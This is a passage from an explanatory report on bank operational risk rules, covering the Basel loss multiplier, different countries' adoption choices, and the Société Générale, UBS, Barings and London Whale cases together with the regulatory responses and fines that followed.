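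Capital also falls slowly when a bank reduces its losses. If the bank halves its losses to €0.1 billion a year, its capital requirement falls by 17 per cent, but the full reduction takes ten years. Giulio Mignola, who had thought the 99.9 per cent standard for models impossible to meet, also criticised the formula that replaced them. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) found that the formula responded poorly to changes in a bank's risks and could not distinguish between different risk profiles. They tested the 2016 draft, which the committee later revised, but the example above uses the final version.

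The Basel Committee did try to protect the quality of the loss record:

- A bank must count every loss of €20,000 or more, although a national regulator can raise the threshold to €100,000 for all but the smallest banks.
- It can subtract money it has recovered, including insurance payouts, but only once the money has arrived.
- If its data are not good enough, it must hold at least the full BIC, so a bank with low losses has to keep good records to benefit from them.
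- Banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less normally have a multiplier of 1, whatever their losses.

A bank can also ask its supervisor to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, for example because it has sold the business that made the loss. Supervisors should rarely agree, and they must consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere in the bank. Closing a rogue trader's desk would therefore not justify excluding the loss if other desks relied on the same back office.

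All of this affects capital only where the multiplier is in use. The standard allows a national regulator to set it at 1 for every bank. The example bank would then hold €2.97 billion both before and after the €5 billion loss, unless the loss changed the income and expense figures in the business indicator.

### Whether past losses should count

Fairness is part of the case for the multiplier. Without it, as one respondent to the British consultation objected, a bank that keeps losing money through bad controls holds the same capital as a careful bank of the same size. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the example bank with no losses holds €3.0 billion instead of €1.6 billion.

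In a 2023 paper published by the Federal Reserve and cited by the Risk Accounting Standards Board, Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found that a bank's past operational losses help to forecast its later ones, even after allowing for a wide range of financial characteristics. This is probably because losses reflect things that are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of the bank's controls and its appetite for risk.

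However, the same research found that the number of losses generally predicts better than their size. The multiplier uses only the total amount, so a single €5 billion loss has the same effect as 5,000 losses of €1 million, although the 5,000 losses are probably a better sign that a bank can't control its staff. The research supports using loss history, but gives less support to a formula that one rogue trader's loss can dominate.

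The Prudential Regulation Authority rejects a mechanical link to past losses because very large losses are so rare that they are generally poor predictors. This argument is strongest for huge single losses, on which the American research relies least, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. ORX, an association through which banks share data on operational losses, summarises the authority's other objections in its *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. One is that the ten-year window gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year, even if the bank has changed its business since. Another is that the multiplier flattens out as losses grow, which can make the formula too soft on a bank with a terrible record. The authority preferred to deal with banks that had suffered large losses through its own, more flexible review.

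Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, noted that operational risk was the only part of that year's American proposal that based capital on a bank's past. The rules for credit and market risk are based on what a bank holds today. The consultancy added that extra capital could even be counterproductive, given the importance and cost of insurance and internal controls.

Legal settlements are a further difficulty because they count as operational losses but can come years after the conduct, when other managers are in charge and the bank has left the business. After the 2008 crisis, settlements over mortgage securities were among the largest losses at big American banks. Large settlements also make the requirement less sensitive to later losses. If settlements had already raised the example bank's average losses to €1 billion a year, it would hold €5.0 billion, and a €5 billion rogue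 trading loss would add only about €0.7 billion, half as much as in the earlier example. Excluding old settlements would help, but supervisors would then have to decide case by case which losses count, and the committee had wanted a formula that treated all banks alike.

### What countries have chosen

The European Union, Britain and the United States have all decided, or propose, to leave past losses out. ORX lists several countries that use them:

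| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do past losses change the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | not set | Yes |
| United States | not set (proposed in March 2026) | No |

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), published on 20 January, confirms that Britain's final rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The authority had announced a one-year delay in January 2025 because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards and was weighing competitiveness and growth. It made no substantive change to the operational risk rules in the final version.

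Past losses can still affect a British bank's capital through the supervisor's review. The Prudential Regulation Authority can add its own requirement on top of the formula, using its judgement about how far earlier losses bear on future ones, so it may well require a bank to hold more capital after a rogue trading loss. It expects to adjust these additions so that the total operational risk requirement stays the same for most banks when the new formula takes effect.

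British banks welcomed the fixed multiplier. In *Chapter 8* (2023), its response to the consultation, the banking trade body UK Finance asked why banks should still have to report ten years of losses that no longer affected the formula. The authority nevertheless aligned its rules on collecting loss data with the Basel standard, which requires all but the smallest banks to publish their annual losses for the last ten years even where the multiplier is 1. Investors can therefore make the comparison that the formula leaves out.

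The United States included the multiplier in its 2023 proposal but left it out of a revised plan in September 2024. Travis Hill, then vice-chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had objected that the proposal "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk". *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* describes a second pressure, to remove anything that made the American rules tougher than Europe's. The EU had fixed the multiplier at 1, so an American bank with a bad record would have faced a charge that its European competitors avoided.

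The proposal that American regulators issued in March 2026, which replaces the 2023 version, does the same. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, a bank's risk-weighted assets for operational risk would be 12.5 times its BIC, with no adjustment for losses. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that activities with a history of low operational risk, such as investment management, would carry lower charges. The full set of rules would generally apply to banks with at least $700 billion of assets, up from $100 billion in the 2023 version. The public could comment until 18 June 2026.

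The new charge would raise the largest American banks' capital requirements for operational risk. But Federal Reserve staff said in the *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) that planned changes to the annual stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in a severe recession, would reduce the projected losses from operational risk and trading, roughly offsetting the increase. Staff expected the whole package, including the stress test changes, to lower the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8 per cent. In the Financial Services Forum's *Joint trades comment on regulatory capital and standardized approach for risk-weighted assets* (2026), trade groups objected that parts of the framework still overlapped and would make banks hold too much capital for operational risk.

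National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that Hill, by now the corporation's chairman, still doubted that a complex formula could measure operational risk accurately and asked for views on something simpler. The Risk Accounting Standards Board wants supervisors to collect direct evidence of how well a bank runs, such as unresolved audit findings, overdue repairs to controls and near misses. This resembles Krawiec's idea of tying the charge to measures such as back-office staffing, but the board proposes only a trial to see whether such evidence predicts losses, and does not want it to reduce any bank's required capital automatically.

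## Société Générale in 2008 and the guidance on trading controls

Capital formulas don't specify how a bank should monitor its traders. The Basel Committee has covered that in separate guidance since 1998. The guidance faced a serious test in January 2008, when Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had secretly bet €49 billion on European share prices. After closing the position, the bank had lost €4.9 billion. Its control staff had already raised dozens of alerts about his trades.

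### The guidance before 2008

The Basel Committee issued its first general guidance on internal controls in September 1998, three years after the Barings and Daiwa losses. *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems* (1998) groups its thirteen principles under management oversight and the control culture, recognising and assessing risk, control activities and the segregation of duties, information and communication, monitoring and correcting deficiencies, and evaluation by supervisors. The principles are broad enough to fit almost any bank. In *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), the committee acknowledged that some banks might not yet have put every part of the guidance into practice, but said that they were working towards it.

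The Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003) set out similar principles for operational risk and let the exact approach vary with a bank's size and complexity. A rulebook summary, Thomson Reuters' *Basel Committee*, lists board oversight, clear lines of responsibility and segregation of duties among the main elements. The 2003 paper also advised banks to investigate returns that seemed out of line with reasonable expectations, such as high profits from supposedly low-risk trading, which Leeson had reported at Barings.

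### Kerviel's positions

Kerviel worked on the Delta One desk. He traded turbo warrants, which are options that lapse if the price of the underlying share or index reaches a set level, and hedged the bank's exposure to them. He could also exploit small pricing differences between similar products. Like Leeson's authorised business, this was supposed to carry little market risk.

From 2005 he also made outright bets, at first on individual shares and later on share indices. He hid them by recording fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which he removed before anyone confirmed or settled them. The bank's internal inspectors, who published their findings in Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), identified more than 1,000 false entries. They reconstructed the hidden positions:

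| Period | Largest hidden position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2006 | about €135 million, mostly in shares | small |
| January to August 2007 | €28 billion on falling indices | part of the €1.5 billion profit for 2007 |
| September to November 2007 | €30 billion on falling indices | part of the €1.5 billion profit for 2007 |
| 2 to 18 January 2008 | €49 billion on rising indices | €6.4 billion loss |

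The €4.9 billion figure is the January loss of €6.4 billion minus the previous year's profit. An average fall of about 13 per cent between buying and selling produced that loss on a position of €49 billion.

Leeson and Rusnak gambled to recover earlier losses, but Kerviel finished 2007 with a huge profit, which he also had to hide because he couldn't explain it. The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen money, but he stood to gain a bigger bonus because he included some of the hidden profit in his declared results. According to the interim inquiry in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

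The risk limit for his desk was €125 million, and his position in January 2008 was almost 400 times as large. But the limit applied to the desk's net position (purchases minus sales), and the fictitious trades kept that figure low.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008, defining an alert as an e-mail exchange in which control staff had noticed an anomaly. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other ten, but only one alert exposed him. Press reports put the number at 75, the total in the interim inquiry's table.

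In April 2007 and again in May, the middle office told two of Jérôme Kerviel's superiors about anomalies that he had not explained coherently, and neither reacted. In June, staff who compared accounts across the group found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion on his main book. In July, others noticed a €7 billion trade with a fictitious counterparty.

The bank also received an outside warning in November 2007, when the German derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to it twice about Kerviel's trading. Eurex mentioned a purchase of 6,000 index futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department sent Kerviel's explanations to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did nothing.

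Société Générale's inspectors concluded that control staff had followed their procedures in most cases. The procedures required staff to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel helped them do so by cancelling or changing the trade they had asked about. Seven times he produced a forged e-mail. Staff had no instruction to verify his explanations or to tell a superior when the sums were large. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's controls for the board, also found no systematic procedure for collecting warnings and passing them up the hierarchy. Different units dealt with different products and anomalies, so nobody saw how many anomalies involved the same trader.

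The 74 alerts about Kerviel are hard to interpret because the inspectors did not say how many an honest trader would generate. They searched the bank's other trading businesses for his methods and for similar warning signs, such as untaken leave or fast-growing profits. They examined 315 people and found that none had used his methods. A single warning sign was therefore weak evidence, and the bank could hardly have treated each one as a probable fraud. It needed a way to notice when many warning signs involved the same person.

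Kerviel's managers have less of an excuse. His desk had no head from 12 January to 1 April 2007, just as he began to build the large positions, and in March he approved the earnings of his own main book. The new head had no trading experience and checked little beyond the net position. He did not analyse the daily cash statements, which showed a surplus of €1.3 billion on Kerviel's main book at the end of the year. He also did not ask how Kerviel could have earned €25 million for the bank's own account in 2007. The inspectors later estimated that Kerviel's authorised trading of that kind had made about €3 million. The Basel Committee had told banks in 2003 to look for this pattern.

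Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. The bank's own inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither his methods nor the size of his positions, although one manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets that Kerviel closed within the day. The criminal investigation kept the inspectors from questioning some of the people involved. A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

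A capital calculation led to Kerviel's exposure. In early January 2008, eight of his fictitious trades produced a very high risk figure for one outside bank. Risk staff queried it but closed the matter after Kerviel cancelled the trades. The accountants who calculated the bank's capital requirements were using data from before the cancellation, so they came across the same eight trades on 15 January. They kept asking questions because they couldn't understand his answers. By Friday 18 January the query had reached his managers. The next day the bank learned that the trades were fictitious by calling his supposed counterparty, which had also been the decisive check at Allfirst.

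### The French report and the fine

Christine Lagarde, the finance minister, delivered a report to the prime minister on 4 February, eleven days after the bank announced the loss. The published text, Vie publique's *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008), lists the controls that might have caught Kerviel and recommends improvements. It also covers earlier supervision by the Banking Commission, then France's bank supervisor, which had carried out 17 inspections at Société Générale in 2006 and 2007 and had written to the bank's chairman in March 2007 to ask for stronger controls. Lagarde told the National Assembly's finance committee that the 17 inspections did not mean 17 visits to the trading floor, according to Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Christine Lagarde* (2008).

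On 3 July 2008 the commission reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. The decision appears in CECEI et Commission bancaire's *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). It rests on a French regulation on internal controls, numbered 97-02, which was binding, unlike the Basel guidance. The commission found several breaches:

- The assistants who recorded trades reported to the control side of the bank, but in practice lacked independence from the traders.
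- Traders on Kerviel's desk could create, change and delete trades in the computer system. The bank had a project to stop this, but it was not due to reach his desk until 2008.
- The bank had too few control staff, and the extra people it hired went mainly to businesses that it considered riskier.
- Internal audit had identified some of the weaknesses, but the bank was slow to correct them.

The bank defended its limits on net positions as a suitable way to monitor market risk. The commission accepted that such limits could be suitable, but objected that they did not reveal very large trades, which commit the bank even when another trade appears to offset them. It criticised the bank for having no limits on gross or intraday positions.

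*Revue Banque*, a French banking journal, noted that the proceedings were unusually fast. The fine was close to the legal maximum of €5 million but less than a thousandth of the loss. The bank expected to spend more than €100 million over two years on better controls, according to Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008). The fine alone would not have given a bank a financial reason to improve its controls. Lagarde had already argued that the maximum was too low compared with the cost of effective controls, and wanted to raise it substantially.

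### What regulators asked for

Regulators in other countries responded in the same year. Britain's Financial Services Authority published a notice in its newsletter Market Watch, and FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, issued Regulatory Notice 08-18 on unauthorised trading. Lagarde said she would ask the Basel Committee and its European counterpart, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, to take up her recommendations. The European committee issued guidelines on operational risk in trading in October 2010. Much of this guidance overlaps, and most of it addresses something that went wrong at Société Générale.

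Lagarde and the European committee both wanted banks to monitor gross positions as well as net ones. If a trader buys €5 billion of index futures and records a fictitious sale of the same amount, the net position is zero but the gross position is €10 billion. Legitimate arbitrage also produces large gross positions, so banks have to set gross limits carefully. But by the end of March 2007, Kerviel had a real position of €5.5 billion on a desk with a net limit of €125 million. A gross limit could have prompted questions about his trading roughly ten months before the bank caught him.

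Kerviel also depended on being able to cancel trades, and the bank had no control covering cancelled or amended trades. Lagarde's report recommended that banks record and analyse them, and FINRA included unusual patterns of cancellations and corrections among its warning signs. A count of these trades for each trader might have been enough to make him stand out. The bank's inspectors thought such checks would probably have identified the fraud.

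Banks already knew they should confirm trades with the other party, but Société Générale did not do this for trades between parts of its own group, and Kerviel used fictitious trades of that sort. Lagarde therefore asked banks to check every trade against the counterparty's records, including those of counterparties in the same group.

The bank also had a rule on leave. Four times, a manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanation that his father had died and let him stay at his desk. The European guidelines and the Basel Committee's 2011 principles later specified at least two consecutive weeks away. The rule works best if someone else runs the absent trader's book and examines its contents.

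The European committee wanted reporting systems that would warn management about suspicious trades, so that alerts would not stop at the middle office. Lagarde's report went further on one point, suggesting that banks should have to tell the Banking Commission about serious breaches of their own rules, even when a breach had caused no loss. Such a duty might have applied in July 2005, when Kerviel's manager found that he had an unauthorised position of about €10 million in one company's shares and gave him an informal reprimand.

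Regulators focused less on pay, at least at first. Lagarde's recommendations leave it out, although a bonus was the only personal benefit the inspectors could identify. The European committee later asked banks to take operational risk into account when setting traders' targets and assessing their performance. This request was much milder than Goodhart's proposal to control pay instead of capital.

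The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2011) replaced the 2003 guidance. In 2014 the Committee reviewed banks' implementation of the principles and found that banks had not adequately implemented several of them. It revised the principles in March 2021, adding guidance on how to divide responsibility between business units, risk staff and auditors, and a new principle on information technology. The Committee's *Principle 26* (2024) still lists the 1998 framework as a reference for supervisors who assess a bank's controls.

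### Old rules and new ones

Regulators can be criticised for repeating rules that banks already knew and had not followed. Lagarde's report, as published by Vie publique, concedes that many of the practices it recommends were already in use and that the task was to apply them systematically. Confirmations and two-week leave were both among the lessons drawn in the United States from Daiwa. Didier Migaud, who chaired the finance committee, told Lagarde at the Assemblée nationale hearing that new rules would achieve little if people could get round them as easily as the old ones. UBS discovered a rogue trader of its own less than a year after the European guidelines came out.

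The criticism is fair for staff leave, where Société Générale had a rule and did not enforce it, but less fair for gross positions and cancelled trades, where the bank had no control. The general principles of 1998 did not include an instruction to count cancelled trades, so a bank could believe it was following them without counting any.

Specific guidance also gives supervisors something concrete to check. An examiner can ask for the names of traders who haven't taken two weeks off in the past year, and will either get a list or find out that the bank doesn't keep one. That is more informative than the presentation a bank will give when asked whether its control culture is strong. The Banking Commission inspected Société Générale repeatedly before the fraud came to light, but fined it only afterwards. If the rules had explicitly required gross limits in 2006, inspectors could have noticed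 on an ordinary visit that Kerviel's desk had none.

Specific rules tend to target the methods used in the last fraud. Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader and knew the bank's control procedures. The next rogue trader can also read the published guidance, and may choose a method that leaves few cancelled trades. An examiner can confirm that a control exists without learning whether anyone acts on its results, and failure to act on them was the larger problem at Société Générale. Its existing checks produced 38 alerts directly linked to the fraud before the one that exposed it. A rule can require staff to send such alerts to a manager, but the manager must still be willing to investigate them, and in this case only the bank was fined for the control failures.

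## UBS in 2011 and the limits of the earlier rules on managers

In September 2011 the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London office, had lost $2.3 billion on hidden bets. UBS had reviewed its defences against rogue traders after the Société Générale loss of 2008, and Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had been satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. After the loss, the British and Swiss regulators took action against the bank. The FSA could also punish individual managers, but its first attempt to punish one purely for poor supervision, in an unrelated UBS case, failed in April 2012.

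### How Adoboli hid his positions

Adoboli's desk traded index futures and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. It could hold a net position of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Like Jérôme Kerviel in Paris, Adoboli bet far more than this on share indices and made the bets look hedged. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) describes three methods:

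- He recorded futures trades with a counterparty called simply "internal". The system did not ask which part of UBS this was, or create a matching entry on the other side.
- He booked real futures trades late, which let him manipulate the desk's profit and loss.
- He invented ETF trades, some with delayed settlement dates, and altered the prices of others.

Adoboli also had a mechanism for smoothing profits and losses that he called the "umbrella", according to the Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012). He had been concealing unauthorised trades since December 2008, at first on a much smaller scale. In November 2012 a London court convicted him of fraud, acquitted him of false accounting and sent him to prison for seven years.

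UBS absorbed the loss easily. Its *Third Quarter 2011 Report* (2011) puts the loss at 1.95 billion Swiss francs, about 5 per cent of core capital. The bank still made a profit that quarter, but only because of other gains, including 1.8 billion francs from a fall in the value of its own debt. The FSA found that no clients or other third parties lost money, which fits Goodhart's argument that rogue trading mostly hurts a bank's own shareholders.

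### Warnings that went to the wrong people

In April 2011 UBS moved the ETF desk into a new division. The desk's supervisor had sat close to the traders in London, but his replacement was in New York, and nobody made specific arrangements to hand over the monitoring. Reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades kept going to the old supervisor, who acknowledged the warnings although he no longer supervised the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and from then on UBS sent it only to the traders.

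The New York supervisor still had some reasons to worry. The desk broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. Adoboli told him that one of these breaches, a position of more than $200 million, had made $6 million. The supervisor congratulated him and then reminded him that he needed permission to exceed the limit. The desk's revenue had also jumped from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. Its managers expected some increase because they had raised its limits, but they never asked how the desk had earned so much more.

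Three control units were also supposed to monitor trading. Operations checked that the bank recorded and settled trades correctly, Product Control checked the profits, and Risk Control measured the risks. Operations saw its job as helping traders to clear discrepancies. Its junior staff had come to expect many discrepancies from the ETF desk, so they didn't look further. Some middle office staff also hoped to become traders. In August, Adoboli asked Product Control to leave $1.6 billion of supposed booking errors out of the profit figures, and a junior controller agreed without adequately challenging him or telling a superior. On 24 August, three weeks before UBS discovered the loss, a finance committee discussed an unexplained item of 209 million francs from the desk and decided that no money was at risk.

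### What UBS had learned from Société Générale

UBS used the FSA's 2008 notice on rogue trading in an internal review that July. The review found nothing that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period. It did find that reports on cancelled and amended trades were not revealing abnormal patterns, that supervisors lacked useful information, and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. The reviewers also suggested reviewing the ETF business separately because it was more complex.

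In a follow-up in December 2010, UBS concluded that it had dealt with all of this. It had installed software called the Supervisory Control Portal to send supervisors reports and alerts, and had trained control staff to ask harder questions. It dropped the idea of an ETF review because its internal auditors had recently covered the desk, where Adoboli had by then been hiding trades for two years.

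The auditors had noticed part of the problem. In June 2010 they found that desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated this a medium risk, so it did not go to the board's committees and they could close the matter without testing the remedy. In July 2011 they raised a more serious concern about the data feeding the portal and gave managers until 31 December to deal with it.

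The European guidelines of October 2010 had also covered several of the failures:

| What the guidelines asked for | What happened at UBS |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of gross positions as well as net ones | The desk's limits applied to its net position, and the system for entering trades had no filter for very large ones |
| Reports that warn management of suspicious trades | The reports went to a supervisor who had left the desk, or to the traders |
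| Attention to operational risk when assessing traders | Adoboli received pay rises, bonuses and a place on a management programme despite clear and repeated breaches of the rules |

UBS had most of the necessary controls, at least on paper, whereas Société Générale lacked some of them. In explaining the loss, UBS said that its systems had detected unexplained activity but staff did not sufficiently investigate it. This weakens the case for specific guidance as a remedy. If an examiner had asked in the summer of 2011 whether UBS reported cancelled trades to supervisors, the bank would have truthfully said that it had software to do so. The examiner would have found the fault only by asking the New York supervisor for the previous week's report.

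### The fine and the Swiss measures

The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012 for failing to run its business with due skill, care and diligence and failing to take reasonable care to control it. The FSA based the fine on the previous year's revenue from Adoboli's division, excluding his losses. It set the fine at 15 per cent of that revenue, or £42.4 million, to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then took off 30 per cent because UBS settled early. UBS had been fined before for poor supervision in another London business, but the FSA weighed this against the bank's cooperation and made no adjustment for either.

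The fine was about 2 per cent of the loss, a much larger share than Société Générale paid in France but still small. UBS's disciplinary measures may have mattered more to the employees involved. The bank clawed back bonuses and withheld half of their deferred pay, more than £34 million in total.

FINMA cannot impose fines, as Private Banker International noted, so it restricted UBS's business instead. The investment bank could not make acquisitions and needed FINMA's approval for new ventures that would make its operations more complex. FINMA also capped the investment bank's risk-weighted assets, lowering the cap in steps from 2012 to 2015, and set a separate cap for the London branch. A bank can meet a higher capital charge by raising more capital, but such a cap forces it to give up business. FINMA then appointed an independent investigator to check that UBS carried out its corrective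 measures, and planned to have an audit firm test whether they worked.

In November 2012, FINMA was still considering whether UBS should hold more capital against operational risk. In October 2013, it demanded that UBS add about 28 billion francs to its risk-weighted assets, which cut the bank's main capital ratio by 1.3 percentage points. UBS said that FINMA had compared the bank's recent losses with the capital it held for operational risk, according to Financial Planning's *UBS Profitability Goal Delayed by Regulator's Capital Demand*. Adoboli's loss was one of those losses, but probably not the main one. At the end of 2013, FINMA and UBS replaced that amount with 22.5 billion francs, which UBS said covered litigation, regulatory and similar matters.

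### Approved, but for what?

UBS's chief executive, Oswald Grübel, resigned ten days after the discovery, and the bank said he felt it his duty to take full responsibility. Private Banker International reported that the two heads of its global equities business, François Gouws and Yassine Bouhara, also resigned. All three left without a regulator having to prove anything against them. FINMA's *UBS unauthorised trading* (2012) and the FSA's notice show that both regulators brought their proceedings against UBS itself. In a later case about currency trading at UBS, FINMA went further and announced proceedings against eleven individuals (FINMA, 2014).

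In Britain the FSA could act against individuals under the Approved Persons Regime. *UK Government Considers Radical Changes to Approved Persons Regime* (Anderson, 2013) describes the regime as a system of registration and standards for directors, senior managers and customer-facing staff. The FSA approved each person for one or more "controlled functions", such as chief executive or "significant management". Approved persons had to follow a set of principles. Principle 1 required integrity, Principle 4 required openness with the regulator, and Principle 7 required senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they ran complied with the rules. Breaching a principle was misconduct, for which the FSA could fine the person.

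The regime recorded that a person was fit to do a type of job at a particular firm, but not which desks, systems or risks that person was responsible for. If something went wrong, investigators had to work this out from organisation charts, e-mails and the memories of people who had reason to understate their own role.

### The Barings directors

After Barings collapsed, the British government used company law against its directors. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must ban a director of an insolvent company from managing companies if his conduct shows that he is unfit to do so. The ban is meant to protect the public in future, so the government does not have to prove that the director caused the loss.

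The main case, Re Barings plc (No 5), concerned three men. In November 1998 Mr Justice Jonathan Parker banned Andrew Tuckey, the group's deputy chairman, for four years, Anthony Gamby for five, and Ronald Baker, who was Leeson's product manager, for six. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a case study of the judgment, sets out the duties that he formulated:

1. Directors must acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the company's business to do their jobs.
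2. They may delegate work, and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise it.
3. How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including the director's role in the company.

The judge also thought it reasonable to expect more of higher-paid directors. The Barings directors had left Leeson in charge of his own back office, never had anyone assess his business objectively and did not challenge his requests for money, which totalled £300 million. A director who did not understand the business could not supervise it, so ignorance was part of the failure and could not excuse it. The judge described Tuckey's conduct as "non-management" and found that Baker had made no serious attempt to do his job.

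The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and courts disqualified seven other Barings directors. One of the disqualified directors, Peter Norris, obtained permission to serve as a director of a particular company despite his ban, according to O'Hanlon (1998) in *Law Report*. The duty to supervise delegated work remains settled law, as the law firm Mills & Reeve noted in *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022).

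Barings shows that a court could hold managers accountable for leaving a rogue trader unsupervised. But it was an unusually easy case, because the directors had done so little. The judge required a high degree of incompetence, and a director who had asked some questions and accepted poor answers might well have escaped sanction. The section of the Act that the government used also applies only if the company becomes insolvent. UBS and Société Générale survived their losses, so the government could not have used it against their directors.

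### John Pottage

John Pottage became chief executive of UBS's wealth management business in Britain in September 2006. The following July he ordered a comprehensive review of its controls, which led to a large overhaul. The FSA decided he should have acted sooner and fined him £100,000 under Principle 7. Professional Adviser's *FSA loses supervision test case* describes this as the regulator's first attempt to punish a senior manager for inadequate supervision rather than for his own errors.

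The FSA said that Pottage had not assessed the business properly when he arrived, and had not monitored it well enough afterwards to see how bad its controls were. He referred the decision to the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's penalties.

In April 2012 the tribunal agreed that the business had serious flaws in its handling of operational risk, its compliance checks and the information it gave managers, but it cleared Pottage. According to the Law Gazette's law report *Financial services*, the tribunal found too little evidence that, when he made his initial assessment, he could see signs of trouble that required him to "dig deeper" or start a major overhaul. It found that he then took reasonable steps by dealing with problems as they came up, and that waiting until July 2007 to order the full review was within the bounds of reasonableness.

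The FSA proved that the controls were bad, but not that Pottage's response to them was unreasonable given what he could see at the time. That standard is fair to a new chief executive, who cannot rebuild a business immediately. But poor management information was one of the flaws the FSA proved, and the worse a manager's information is, the fewer warning signs he sees and the more reasonable his inaction looks. The Barings judgment addresses this problem by requiring directors to keep themselves informed. The FSA's complaint about the initial assessment rested on a similar idea, but Pottage, unlike the Barings directors, had made a real effort to inform himself.

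Two advisers lower down in UBS's London wealth management operations fared much worse. Sachin Karpe had concealed losses from unauthorised trading by moving money between client accounts. The same tribunal upheld bans on him and his colleague Laila Karan, and directed the FSA to fine him £1.25 million and her £75,000, according to the law firm Orrick. The FSA could show from their own actions that they had lacked integrity.

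### Achilles Macris

Achilles Macris ran the international arm of the JPMorgan investment office that made the "London Whale" trades in 2012. The bank paid $920 million in fines over the trades the following year, according to International Adviser's *FCA fines ex-JP Morgan boss over 'London Whale' trades* (2016). In February 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over from the FSA, fined Macris £792,900 for breaking Principle 4 by failing to keep the regulator informed, rather than for the loss.

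The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) focuses on two conversations. On 27 March 2012 Macris told JPMorgan's senior management that he was putting the portfolio into "a kind of crisis mode". The next day he was the most senior JPMorgan manager at a routine supervision meeting, where the regulator heard that the portfolio had lost $200 million and had been hard to rebalance, but was now balanced. Macris knew that the loss was closer to $290 million, that the portfolio had breached a risk limit, and that senior management had halted most trading in it five days before the meeting.

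JPMorgan arranged the second conversation, a telephone call on 10 April, to correct press reports about the size of its positions. By then Macris knew of losses of about $610 million and expected that day's trading to add at least $100 million. He allowed the regulator to be told that nothing material had changed since the meeting, and that one measure of the portfolio's risk had halved partly because of a hedge. The measure had fallen mainly because the bank had changed its model.

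The FCA did not require a full confession, because in its view even a general indication of cause for concern would have let it ask its own questions. It found that Macris had been negligent and started from a fine of 20 per cent of his annual income of £6.3 million. It reduced that by 10 per cent because JPMorgan had already clawed back some of his pay, then by 30 per cent because he settled.

The FCA allowed a third of that last discount as an exception, reasoning that the nature or seriousness of the case had changed substantially and that Macris might have settled earlier if the case had started on a different basis. In *Achilles Macris Responds To Financial Conduct Authority Notice*, Macris (2016) called the outcome "a major climb-down" because, he said, the FCA's 2013 notice to JPMorgan had accused him of deliberately misleading the regulator.

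The FCA's own findings suggest why it would have struggled to blame him for the loss. He had strategic oversight of the portfolio but did not supervise it from day to day. In January he rebuked the traders for doing too much business and told them he could not approve their plan because the possible losses exceeded his authority. At a meeting on 3 February he argued for winding the portfolio down gradually, but senior management chose the traders' plan.

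### What regulators could not prove

To punish a manager for poor supervision, the regulator had to show that he was responsible for the area that failed, that he saw or should have seen the warning signs, and that his response was unreasonable. The UBS reorganisation of April 2011 split the first two conditions between two managers. Responsibility for the desk moved to a new supervisor in New York, who did not receive the reports that still went to the old supervisor in London.

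A case against the New York supervisor would have had some chance of success, since he knew about the broken limits and could see the jump in revenue. But he had reminded the desk of the rules and told his own supervisor about one of the breaches. A tribunal might have considered that enough after the Pottage decision, which came seven months before the UBS fine.

Big banks often use matrix management, in which a trader answers to one manager for the product he trades and to another for the office he works in. This has advantages, because a manager in New York may understand a product better than anyone in the London office. But it gives each manager a plausible reason to think the other is supervising him. Leeson had several such reporting lines at Barings.

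Committees cause a different problem, because a regulator can show that a decision was wrong, and perhaps careless, without being able to show whose conduct fell below a reasonable standard. When the UBS finance committee decided on 24 August that no money was at risk, each member could say he had relied on colleagues who knew the desk better. The case against Macris avoided these difficulties because Principle 4 placed the duty on him personally. There were records of what he knew, and he was in the room and on the telephone when the regulator received the wrong impression.

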